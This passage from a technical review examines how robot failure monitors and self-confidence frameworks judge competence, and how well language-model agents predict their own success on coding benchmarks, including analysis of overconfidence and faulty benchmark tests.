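| Alarm in every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
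| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, so the varied runs seem to help. But with π0 on the real arm, both scored well below a rule that raises an alarm in every run. That rule is impractical because the robot would never finish a task, but a monitor that scores below it is missing many failures. The real-arm monitors had few examples to learn from. With π0, SAFE trained on 44 runs, and SAFECAST had another 32 available.

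### Are recorded failures necessary?

Recorded failures are hard to collect because someone has to let a robot fail, for example by dropping things. Lee and Har point out that this can be unsafe and that the recorded failures may not resemble those in a new setting. Successful demonstrations usually exist already, because the policy was trained on them.

The argument for using failed runs to predict failure is that a vision-language-action model (VLA) that can follow many instructions will often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. In Lee and Har's simulations, the AUROC of random network distillation (RND) ranged from 0.97 in one set of altered scenes to 0.54 in another. Park and colleagues make a similar argument from the drop in novelty scores on new tasks, but they also used features from failed runs to compute those scores, so their results don't show how well scores based only on successful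 runs would perform.

Even methods that don't train on failures tend to use some. PFD involves no training, but somebody has to choose how strongly to alter the weights. On the real arm, Lee and Har chose the strength by comparing 20 successful runs with ten failed ones, and they could not have known which strength to use without the failures. The AUROC on those runs was 0.75 at the strength they chose and 0.40, worse than chance, at three times that strength.

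Successful runs may be enough to train a monitor for a robot with one narrow task, but the evidence favours including failures when the robot runs a vision-language-action (VLA) model with many tasks. Testing either kind of monitor requires failures, since there is no other way to measure the share it catches. The test needs more than a handful, because a monitor that caught all 20 failures in a test could still be missing up to 14% of failures overall, at the 95% confidence level.

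### What the alarm threshold promises

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal prediction. Lee and Har treat each successful run as one case, scored by the monitor's highest output during the run. With 50 calibration runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the 49th smallest score. With the 20 runs on the real arm, it was the largest. The guarantee covers only false alarms. If the next successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the chance of a false alarm at any point in it is at most 5%.

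SAFE and Hide-and-Seek use a threshold that varies over the run, since a score that is normal during a grasp may be alarming before it. Lee and Har use a constant threshold because a robot in a changed scene may work faster or slower, so its steps would no longer happen at the same times as in the calibration runs.

The guarantee covers only successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false, which rises as failures become rarer.

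The guarantee also doesn't extend to changed conditions, where a monitor is most useful. In Lee and Har's simulations with altered objects, ACE had an AUROC of 0.85 on one group of tasks, so failed runs usually scored higher than successful ones. But with the threshold from the original scenes, its balanced accuracy was 0.54. Rajaprakash and colleagues calibrate on varied scenes to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that this doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

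*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses conformal prediction to help a robot choose a movement. The system samples several plans, predicts how far each is from what a human demonstrator would have done, and executes the one with the smallest predicted distance. Calibration adds the same amount to every prediction, so the robot would choose the same plan without it. Calibration does guarantee that the true distance stays below the calibrated figure for a given share of individual sampled plans. This guarantee doesn't cover the selected plan, because picking the lowest prediction favours plans whose distance the system has underestimated.

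## Judging competence at a whole task

The monitors for robot arms learned from runs that someone had labelled as successes or failures. The labels depended on what that person counted as success, and someone with a stricter standard would have labelled some of the successes as failures. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) includes this dependence in its definition of competence as the skills and behaviour that an evaluator expects from a system if it is to carry out tasks to a desired standard.

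This definition of competence separates the software from its context, which includes the hardware, the surroundings and any constraints on the task, so software that is competent in one building may not be in another. Outcomes are compared with a standard set by an evaluator, who may be a dispatcher, a business owner or a city official. A program inside the robot can apply that standard.

### One robot, two verdicts

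A hypothetical hospital robot carries both laundry and blood samples. Before it sets off, it simulates the trip many times. The trip takes 6 minutes in 60% of the simulations, 9 minutes in 30%, and 20 minutes in the 10% where the robot gets stuck behind a bed.

The laundry needs an average delivery time of less than 10 minutes. The robot's predicted average is 8.3 minutes, so it passes. The blood bank needs 95% of deliveries to arrive within 10 minutes, and only 90% are predicted to, so the robot fails. Both departments use the same predictions but have different requirements, so better predictions would not resolve their disagreement.

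### Planning with a Markov decision process

To simulate a trip, the robot needs a model of its task. Many planners use a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts: the states the robot and its surroundings can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

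The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. It usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, for example, a reward of 100 two steps ahead counts as 81.

Israelsen and colleagues use the example of a truck that delivers doughnuts on a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it and steal the doughnuts. A state consists of the positions of the truck and the gang. The reward is −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 for getting caught, and +1,000 for reaching the destination, so the truck's total reward is zero if it arrives in ten steps.

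A computer can find the best policy on a small network by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. This takes too long on a large network. Monte Carlo tree search instead simulates a sample of possible futures from the current state, down to a chosen depth, and picks the action that turns out best. The resulting policy may be poor if the depth or the sample is too small.

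### Five factors of machine self-confidence

A robot that plans this way already has numbers it can use to judge its competence. Israelsen and colleagues' framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), divides that judgement into five factors.

| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| User intent | Does the MDP describe the task that the user has in mind, and do its rewards match what the user wants? |
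| Model validity | Do the MDP's predictions agree with what happens? |
| Solver quality | Is the policy good enough, given the MDP? |
| Expected outcomes | Are the policy's likely results good enough for the evaluator? |
| Past experience | What do earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest, including attempts by other robots? |

They give formulas for expected outcomes and solver quality only.

It might seem simpler to use the policy's expected reward as a measure of competence. But this number hides how widely the outcomes vary, and designers adjust rewards to make a policy behave well, so the total may mean nothing to a dispatcher. Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare the simulated outcomes with a standard that the evaluator sets separately. In its simplest form, the score is

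outcome score = (G − L) / (G + L),

where G is the average amount by which outcomes beat the standard, counting the others as zero, and L is the average shortfall, calculated the same way. The score runs from −1, when every outcome falls short, to 1, when every outcome beats the standard.

With a limit of 10 minutes, the hospital robot is 4 minutes early in 60% of its simulations, 1 minute early in 30% and 10 minutes late in 10%. G is 2.7 and L is 1, so the score is 0.46. With a limit of 7 minutes, the same simulations give a G of 0.6 and an L of 1.9, so the score is −0.52.

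The score is less sensitive to rare disasters than it may appear. G − L is the average margin, so the score is positive whenever the average outcome beats the standard. It is positive for the blood bank's 10-minute limit, even though the robot fails the bank's actual requirement. Different risks can also produce the same score. A robot that is 1 minute early 75% of the time and 1 minute late 25% of the time scores 0.5, and so does one that is 1 minute early 99% of the time and 33 minutes late the other 1%.

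Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and offer alternatives, including the Omega ratio, which is the probability of meeting the standard divided by the probability of missing it. The hospital robot's ratio at a limit of 10 minutes is 9, below the 19 that the blood bank requires. The Omega ratio is the better choice for yes-or-no requirements.

A test of the outcome score used three road networks, with the best possible policy for each and 1,000 simulated trips. The score was −1 on a network where the truck could not avoid the gang. It rose as the networks offered more ways around the gang, and was positive on the one with several escape routes. Since the policies were optimal, the low scores were due to the roads, not bad planning.

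However, the score alone isn't enough to make that distinction. When the researchers stopped the planner before it had found a good policy, the truck scored −1 even on the network with several escape routes. A dispatcher who saw only that number might look for an easier route even though the truck needed a better computer.

### Comparing the planner with a slower one

The solver-quality score compares the robot's everyday planner with a trusted one, which may need far more time or computing power. To avoid running the trusted planner before every trip, Israelsen and colleagues ran it in advance on 341 random road networks and trained neural networks to predict the mean and spread of its rewards from features of the task.

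The comparison treats each planner's rewards as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The Hellinger distance H between the curves is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap:

H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

The distance alone would exaggerate trivial differences, because two very narrow curves can fail to overlap even if their means are almost equal. The score therefore also includes the difference between the means as a share of R, the full range of rewards in the training tasks:

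M = ±√(|μ₁ − μ₂| / R) × H,

solver score = 2 / (1 + exp(−5M)).

M is positive if the everyday planner has the higher mean and negative if the trusted one does. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign and divides M by 5, but the paper's explanation and worked values fit only the version above. A score of 0 means the everyday planner is much worse than the trusted one, 1 means they are equally good, and 2 means the everyday planner is much better.

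Suppose the everyday planner averages a reward of 400 and the trusted one 500, both with a standard deviation of 100. Then H is 0.34. The score is 0.87 if rewards in the training tasks spanned 4,000, but only 0.60 if they spanned 400, because the same gap is a larger share of that range.

The planners tested were versions of Monte Carlo tree search that looked different numbers of steps ahead. On a network of 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well as the trusted one, which looked 9 ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and only the planners that looked 22 and 28 ahead matched it. Planners that looked 7 and 10 steps ahead did very badly on this larger network, although they were adequate on the small one.

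Looking further ahead didn't always help either. On the large network, the planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that planners with depths from 4 to 19 could detect the danger but not find a way past it, so the truck waited and lost reward at each step.

The trusted planner can also be a poor benchmark. In a test where the truck went where the planner sent it only 25% of the time, a planner of depth 3 slightly outperformed the trusted one of depth 8. The bell curves can hide important differences too, because the truck's rewards tend to form two clusters, one for trips that end in capture and one for trips that succeed. Israelsen and colleagues concede that the approximation is sometimes poor.

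### Why the other three factors are hard

Both formulas take the MDP as given. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) studied the two scores under the assumption that the model perfectly described the task and the robot perfectly understood the user. In their simulated study, reports of these scores helped supervisors decide when to send the truck, but a wrong model would have made the reports wrong too.

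Testing the model requires records of real trips, which a truck doesn't have before its first delivery in a new town. With them, engineers can check whether the observed movements are plausible under the MDP's probabilities. Good statistical tests exist for small models whose probabilities are written down. Israelsen and colleagues describe testing as an open problem for models hidden inside a simulator or a large neural network.

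User intent has two parts. The first is whether the rewards rank outcomes as the user would. Researchers have methods for inferring a person's preferences from behaviour. The second is whether the states include everything relevant to the task. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that measures this. Such a measure would also have to give equal scores to all the MDPs that describe the same task equally well, and there are infinitely many.

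Past experience could supply facts that the MDP lacks. In the doughnut example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to give up a chase early, or to wait in ambush where escape is hardest. Another company's trucks might already have met these ambushes, but the robot would need to decide how far their experience applies to its own route, and nobody has worked out a general formula for that.

A high score on one factor cannot make up for a low score on another, because the outcome score is trustworthy only if the policy is the one the robot will use and the model behind it is sound. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting the scores separately or using the lowest. Averaging them would be a mistake, since four good scores could hide a useless model.

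### Reassessing when predictions fail

An assessment that a robot makes before setting out can go out of date. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* adds a trigger that makes the robot repeat its outcome assessment when its observations diverge from its predictions. This takes less computing time than constant reassessment.

Before setting off, the robot simulates the task and stores the probability of each possible observation at each step. During the task, it calculates a surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the one it made. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.70 to seeing no craters, 0.20 to one, 0.07 to two and 0.03 to three. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03. If the robot runs new simulations from its current position whenever the index falls below 0.05, it does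 so after seeing two craters but not after seeing one.

In this example, the trigger would go off on one step in ten even if the model were perfect, because the probability of two or three craters is 0.10. This is acceptable because a false trigger uses only computing time.

In the paper's simulation, a robot tried to deliver cargo to whichever of three destinations had the highest predicted chance of success. Craters could disable it, and dust made its movements less predictable. When the obstacles stayed where the robot's map showed them, a single assessment at the start did as well as the triggered version, and both made more deliveries than choosing at random. The researchers also tested each method in 100 attempts where they moved the obstacles after ten steps without updating the map. There, the triggered version made significantly more deliveries than the single assessment. In another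 experiment, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and recovered when they disappeared.

The test conditions were favourable. The robot's model had the same rules of movement as the simulated world and lacked only the locations of the new obstacles, which the robot could see from ten squares away and add to its map. The tests therefore show that the method can handle an outdated map, but not whether it can handle wrong rules of movement.

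### Checking the planner's assumptions

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, starts from the assumptions designers build into a robot's software. A mapping program may depend on a sharp camera image, a planner on obstacles staying still, and a motor controller on the robot driving straight. For each assumption, the designer writes a small program, called an alignment checker, that tests during the task whether the assumption holds. Because designers are bound to miss some assumptions, they also write progress checkers, which measure things like average speed and the share of the distance covered.

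The robot then looks up moments in its past runs when the checkers gave similar readings, and compares how long the rest of each run took with how long the planner had expected. Its new prediction is

total time = time so far + planner's estimate of the time left × past ratio of actual to expected time.

Suppose the hospital robot has been travelling for 2 minutes and its planner expects 4 more. In the four most similar past moments, the remaining time was 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 3 times what the planner had expected. Applying these ratios to the current trip gives predicted total times of 6, 6.8, 8 and 14 minutes. If the four count equally, the robot has a 75% chance of arriving within 10 minutes and a 50% chance of arriving within 7. As before, only this last step uses the evaluator's standard, which here is the time limit.

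Cao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks.

| Task | What the researchers made go wrong | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated robot drives to its charger | Camera noise and distortion, wheel speed, drift to one side | 82 runs in two mazes | 82 runs in two other mazes |
| A simulated robot crosses a grid | The robot's MDP differs from the real grid | MDPs with at most one part wrong | MDPs with two parts wrong |
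| A robot arm arranges nine blocks within 300 seconds | Camera settings such as brightness and colour | 30 runs | 30 other runs |

In all three tasks, the predictions reliably separated successes from failures by halfway through the allotted time. They did this much earlier for the charger and the blocks, because an overhead camera showed the whole scene and the checkers could find problems before those problems affected the robot. On the grid, the robot sensed only its immediate surroundings and had to move before it could learn much.

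Alignment checkers generally gave earlier warnings than progress checkers. When the researchers added camera noise a minute into a drive to the charger, the prediction based on alignment checkers dropped at once, while the one based on progress checkers took much longer to fall because the robot had done well until then.

The alignment checkers performed poorly in two other tests. In one, the researchers damaged a simulated robot's wheel so that the robot drove in circles, drifting much more than in any training run. The checkers detected the problem, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time. In the other, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects didn't work as intended, and the prediction based on alignment checkers stayed high for the full minute this went on. The progress checkers detected that the arm was making no progress,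 and predictions that used them fell within 30 to 40 seconds.

The way the method combines past moments helps explain the error with the damaged wheel. It gives more weight to the moments most similar to the present, but the weights always add up to 1, even if none of the moments is similar. The robot therefore produces a probability for a situation unlike any in its records, without any sign that the probability is based on little relevant evidence.

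Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression could fix this, because both use only the predicted probability, which may be 90% whether or not the robot is damaged. A second model that evaluated the first assessment would need more information, such as how far the current moment is from the most similar past one. Cao and colleagues propose checking whether current conditions fall within the robot's experience.

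The other drawback is the work involved. For the charger task, the checkers and predictor took over 2,700 lines of code, while the software that drove the robot took about 1,100. Israelsen and colleagues also argue that a complex system rests on too many assumptions for anyone to list, and that a broken assumption doesn't always lead to failure. For example, the doughnut truck might get through because the gang's motorcycles break down.

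That criticism is only partly fair to Cao and colleagues, whose method learns from past runs how much violations matter. They also found that a subset of checkers can be nearly as good as the full set. Early in runs of the charger task, the sensor checkers alone separated successes from failures well. But a designer can't be sure in advance which subset will be enough.

### Competence as a level of autonomy

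Basich, Zilberstein and colleagues give the evaluator a larger role in their competence-aware systems. Their robot can act at several levels of autonomy, such as asking a person for permission, acting while a person watches, or acting alone. Its competence in a given situation is the level that works best with the person who has authority over it, and it learns that level from the person's feedback.

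Suppose the hospital robot comes to a door. Asking for permission takes 30 seconds. If it goes ahead and its supervisor stops it, it loses 120 seconds. Going ahead is better when the chance of being stopped is below 30/120, or 25%. The supervisor has stopped it 3 times in 20 at automatic doors, so it should go ahead there, but 8 times in 20 at heavy manual doors, where it should ask.

A more cautious supervisor might stop the robot 8 times in 20 at the automatic doors too. The robot would then be competent to go through them on its own with one supervisor but not the other, although its motors, camera and software are the same. Competence therefore depends on a person's responses as well as on a stated standard.

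Israelsen and colleagues note that their own method only gives people scores, while competence-aware planners use such judgements to change what the robot does.

Basich, Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the robot's choice converges to the best level. The supervisor must respond with the same probabilities whenever the robot represents its situation the same way. If a strict supervisor works nights and a lenient one works days, a robot that doesn't record the shift will learn a mixture of their responses that suits neither. The robot must also keep gathering feedback on each option. In the door example, if the supervisor happens to stop the robot twice in its first four attempts, it will estimate a 50% chance of being stopped, and it can't correct that estimate unless it tries again.

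### A wet floor that the model leaves out

The robot can fix an outdated map fairly easily by adding what it sees. An error is harder to fix when the model has no way to represent what has changed. Suppose the hospital robot's MDP includes its position, the doors and the people in the corridor, but not whether the floor is wet. On one morning in five, the floor has just been mopped, so the wheels slip and every trip takes twice as long. The robot can change its estimate of the corridor's average speed, but it cannot represent the corridor as slow on some mornings and normal on others.

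Before departure, FaMSeC's outcome score for the 10-minute limit is 0.46 every morning, because the robot simulates every trip on a dry floor. The solver score doesn't change either, since both planners use the same MDP. A test of model validity could show that recorded trips are slower than the model predicts, but only after several wet mornings. None of these checks measures whether the states cover the task, which is the part of user intent that nobody knows how to calculate.

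The event-triggered version does better at first. On a trip that should take 6 minutes, the robot predicts it will be halfway after 3 and gets there after 6, which is surprising enough to trigger a reassessment. But the new simulations again assume a dry floor, so they predict 3 more minutes and a total of 9, within the limit, when the trip will take 12. The robot's confidence falls because it has lost time, but not by nearly enough.

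Assumption tracking can detect the problem without any concept of a wet floor, because a checker for wheel speed or overall progress would show that the robot is moving too slowly. If the training runs included slippery floors, similar past moments would have taken about twice the expected time, and the prediction would be 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 minutes. If they didn't, the robot is in much the same position as the one with the damaged wheel.

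A competence-aware robot would learn from its supervisor, who can see the puddles. Say one morning in five is wet, and she stops the robot on 80% of trips down the corridor on wet mornings and 5% on dry ones. The robot can't tell the mornings apart, so it learns the average, 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. That's below the 25% threshold, so it goes ahead every morning, which is the wrong decision whenever the floor is wet. More feedback wouldn't help, because its estimate has already converged to the correct average. The robot would first need a way to represent whether the floor is wet.

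Assumption tracking performs best here, mainly because its checkers measure the robot's movement directly. But this result depends on the case chosen. If the mopping didn't change the robot's speed but made it more likely to tip over on a ramp, a speed checker would miss the danger, though the supervisor might detect it.

### The circularity objection

The wet floor is an instance of a more general objection to self-assessment:

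1. To judge its competence, a robot has to predict how its actions will turn out.
2. It makes those predictions with its own model of the world.
3. Errors in that model are a major cause of failure.
4. A calculation that takes a model as given cannot reveal errors in that model.

If all four are true, a robot's assessment cannot be used to predict the failures that its model's errors will cause, so it would be most misleading in the cases where a warning is especially important.

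It's hard to dispute the third premise. The Uber software's missing goal for pedestrians who cross mid-block was an error of this kind.

The objection applies fully to FaMSeC's two working scores, because both are calculations of the kind the fourth premise describes. In principle, the framework could answer it with two other factors, model validity and past experience, which would compare the model with real events. But that answer is mostly a plan, because there are no general methods for calculating those factors.

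The event-triggered version answers part of the objection. By comparing predictions with observations, the robot can detect that its model is wrong, but it then uses the same model to calculate its new confidence. It would be better to treat the triggers themselves as evidence. If past deliveries with three or more triggers arrived on time only half as often as the simulations predicted, the robot could lower its confidence accordingly, even if nobody knew what was wrong with the model.

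Assumption tracking largely avoids the second premise. The planner still estimates the time left, but the correction comes from how long past runs took. The robot now depends on the designer's list of assumptions and the range of its past runs, both of which can also be incomplete. This is still an improvement, because inspecting a list of checkers or adding a training run on a wet floor is much easier than finding an unknown gap in a model.

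Competence-aware systems weaken the first premise, because the robot only has to predict whether its supervisor will stop it, not whether it will slip. This draws on knowledge that the supervisor has and the robot lacks, but it also changes what "competent" means. If the supervisor approves of a dangerous shortcut, the robot's measured competence at taking it goes up. To know whether the robot is safe, someone would have to check the supervisor's judgement against actual outcomes.

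A robot can use evidence that its model did not produce, so the objection doesn't rule out self-assessment. The objection still mostly holds the first time a new kind of problem appears, because there are no past runs or feedback to use. A progress checker can still help if the problem shows up gradually, such as when the robot falls behind schedule. But if the first sign of trouble is the robot sliding down a staircase, the warning comes too late, so someone has to keep the robot away from stairs until engineers have tested it there.

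## How well language-model agents judge their own chances

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for instance to read files or run commands, and receives the result of each call before it chooses the next one. Researchers can ask it for its percentage chance of success at any point, even before it starts. By contrast, Cao and colleagues wrote more than 2,700 lines of code so that a simulated robot could predict whether it would reach its charger.

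### One answer and a whole task

An agent predicting its own success has to estimate the probability that a long series of actions will end in a result that meets the evaluator's standard, not just the probability that one piece of text is correct. It can't work this out from its confidence in the individual steps alone. An agent that is rightly 99% sure of each of 50 independent edits has about a 60% chance of getting them all right. Its chance of success is higher if it can find its mistakes by running the program and then fix them. If it has misunderstood the request, its chance is close to zero, even if every edit is valid code.

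The best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), dealt mostly with answers to questions. It tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. The larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both their accuracy and their calibration.

For open questions, the researchers measured two quantities, P(True) and P(IK). For P(True), they had a model answer a question, then asked it whether its answer was true. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question improved this estimate. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, what share of the model's answers would be correct. If 12 of 30 sampled answers were right,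 the target would be 0.4. After training on trivia, P(IK) still helped to separate the arithmetic and coding questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated on these new kinds of question.

P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general rather than what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues partly tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data. Each model predicted its own success slightly better than the other's. If general difficulty explains most of a model's self-assessment, a different model could give nearly the same estimate.

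### Predicting 1,140 coding tasks in advance

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances on 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench before attempting them. They told each model not to solve the problem but to state its chance of solving it in one attempt, and warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. In a separate run, the model attempted the problem and automatic tests checked its code. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its estimate.

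Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most still gave higher estimates to the problems they went on to solve, with an AUROC above 0.5, the level expected by chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this than weaker ones. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve too. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

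### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A correct submission earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in its context, so it could learn from them.

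The researchers used 271 problems that every tested model had solved and 193 that none had. Nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, can come in 2⁹ = 512 different orders, and each model worked through all 512. (For two models released later, the researchers replaced the few problems that didn't fit.) Half of all contracts were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted everything would break even. The average profit per contract is

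profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted),

in dollars. A model with perfect foresight would make 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many contracts after its failures as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts, so it had not got better at recognising which problems it could solve. Declining at random would have earned nothing, since it lowers both shares in the formula equally, so Sonnet 3.5 must have started to use an existing ability to rank problems.

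The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract. All the models remained overconfident, with average estimates above 50% although they had failed half the time. The set-up made learning easier than it would be in real work. The models read in the prompt that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence, and the test excluded every problem that only some models could solve, which are presumably the hardest to judge.

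Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' decisions made sense given their estimates. Someone who cares only about average profit should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. A model that estimates 80% when the real chance is 40% is therefore rational to accept, but because its estimate is wrong, it expects to make 60 cents and loses 20 on average. The researchers found that in nearly all decisions, a model accepted when its estimate was above some threshold and declined when it was below. The thresholds suggested that the models were risk-averse. A threshold of 80% at a balance of zero, for example, would mean that losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one.

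This is good evidence that the decisions agree with the stated percentages, but weaker evidence of rationality than it may seem. Each model wrote its percentage and then its decision in the same line of text, so the percentage could have influenced the decision. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a rule with a very low threshold will also match at least 95% of its decisions, whatever its estimates are. The researchers also checked that each model behaves as if more money is always better, but this check could not have failed. They calculated the value of each extra dollar from the thresholds, and any threshold between 0 and 100% makes that value positive.

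### More information, not always better estimates

An agent that has read the code and tried a fix should know more about its chances than one that has read only the request. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their third experiment on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls and stated its chance of success after each one.

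Of the ten models tested, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after their first tool call. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

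*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. One agent attempted each task, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The assessing agent could read files but could not run code or tests, which an ordinary programmer would do before approving a fix.

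| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction on reviewing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| The same, after instructions to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC on review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC on review, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

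All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved, both before the work and on ordinary review. The agents' best Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Always predicting each model's real success rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

The agents seemed to discriminate better before the work than after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts a reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance beforehand because it doubted that anyone could find the exact name of a browser setting, then gave 82% after reading a tidy but wrong fix. But GPT's 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. The researchers point out that all three models differ in the same direction. If there were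 no real difference, that would still happen by chance one time in four, or more often if the models tend to struggle with the same tasks. So the experiment doesn't establish that seeing the solution makes discrimination worse, although it gives no sign that seeing it helps.

Average confidence fell during the work. Claude's was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, by which point it was below its real success rate. It fell by 46 points on successful attempts and 38 on failed ones, so falling confidence would have been a poor reason to stop an attempt early. The Sonnet models' confidence moved in the opposite direction in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. There the working agent assessed itself, while here a second agent read an unfinished record with a prompt that told it to look for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may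 depend more on how researchers ask about it than on how the work is going.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing agent to look for problems. One fix that failed was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer thought the added line looked right and gave the fix an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for problems traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and put the chance at 25%.

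On average, this prompt brought the predictions closer to the real success rates. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

For GPT, the extra money achieved nothing that rescaling its confidence couldn't have. The prompt lowered that confidence almost equally on correct fixes (11 points) and incorrect ones (12 points). Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews reduced calibration error to 0.01, but that isn't a great success either. With an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled predictions must be close to 35% for almost every fix, much like the assessor that always stated 0.70.

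Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.09 and 0.18), but they suggest that the prompt helped the models tell failures from successes, a more useful improvement and one that recalibration could not have achieved. The prompt is worth testing on a larger scale, preferably with a reviewer that can execute the code.

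Comparing different companies' models is not an easy way to check whether a prediction is right. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

### When the tests are wrong

All these results use automatic tests to decide which attempts succeeded. If a test rejects a correct fix, an agent that was rightly confident looks overconfident. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, reports that about 30% of them are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 tasks, and software engineers flagged 249.

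Faults in Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks could have lowered the measured success rates by at most 30 points. That would require 30 tasks to be broken and the tests to have rejected correct work by the agents on all of them. The real success rates would then be 65%, 52% and 57%.

It is also very unlikely. Some broken tasks have the opposite fault, with lenient tests that pass an incomplete fix. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the pipeline in 4.1%. Without those tasks, roughly 24% of the benchmark has tests that could wrongly reject good work. The agents would also have failed some of these tasks under fair tests. A more reasonable guess is that they would have done as well on them as on the other 76. GPT solved 35 of those 76, or 46%, so its real success rate over all 100 would also be 46%.

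| Gap between predicted and actual success, in percentage points | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 38 | 55 | 34 |
| If tests rejected correct work on all 30 broken tasks | 8 | 25 | 4 |
| If 24 tasks reject all correct work and are otherwise typical | 27 | 48 | 25 |

Faulty tests explain 79% of the gap for GPT, 55% for Gemini and 88% for Claude on the extreme assumption, and 29%, 13% and 25% on the moderate one. Later results count against the extreme assumption. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks has reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so their tests can't all reject every solution.

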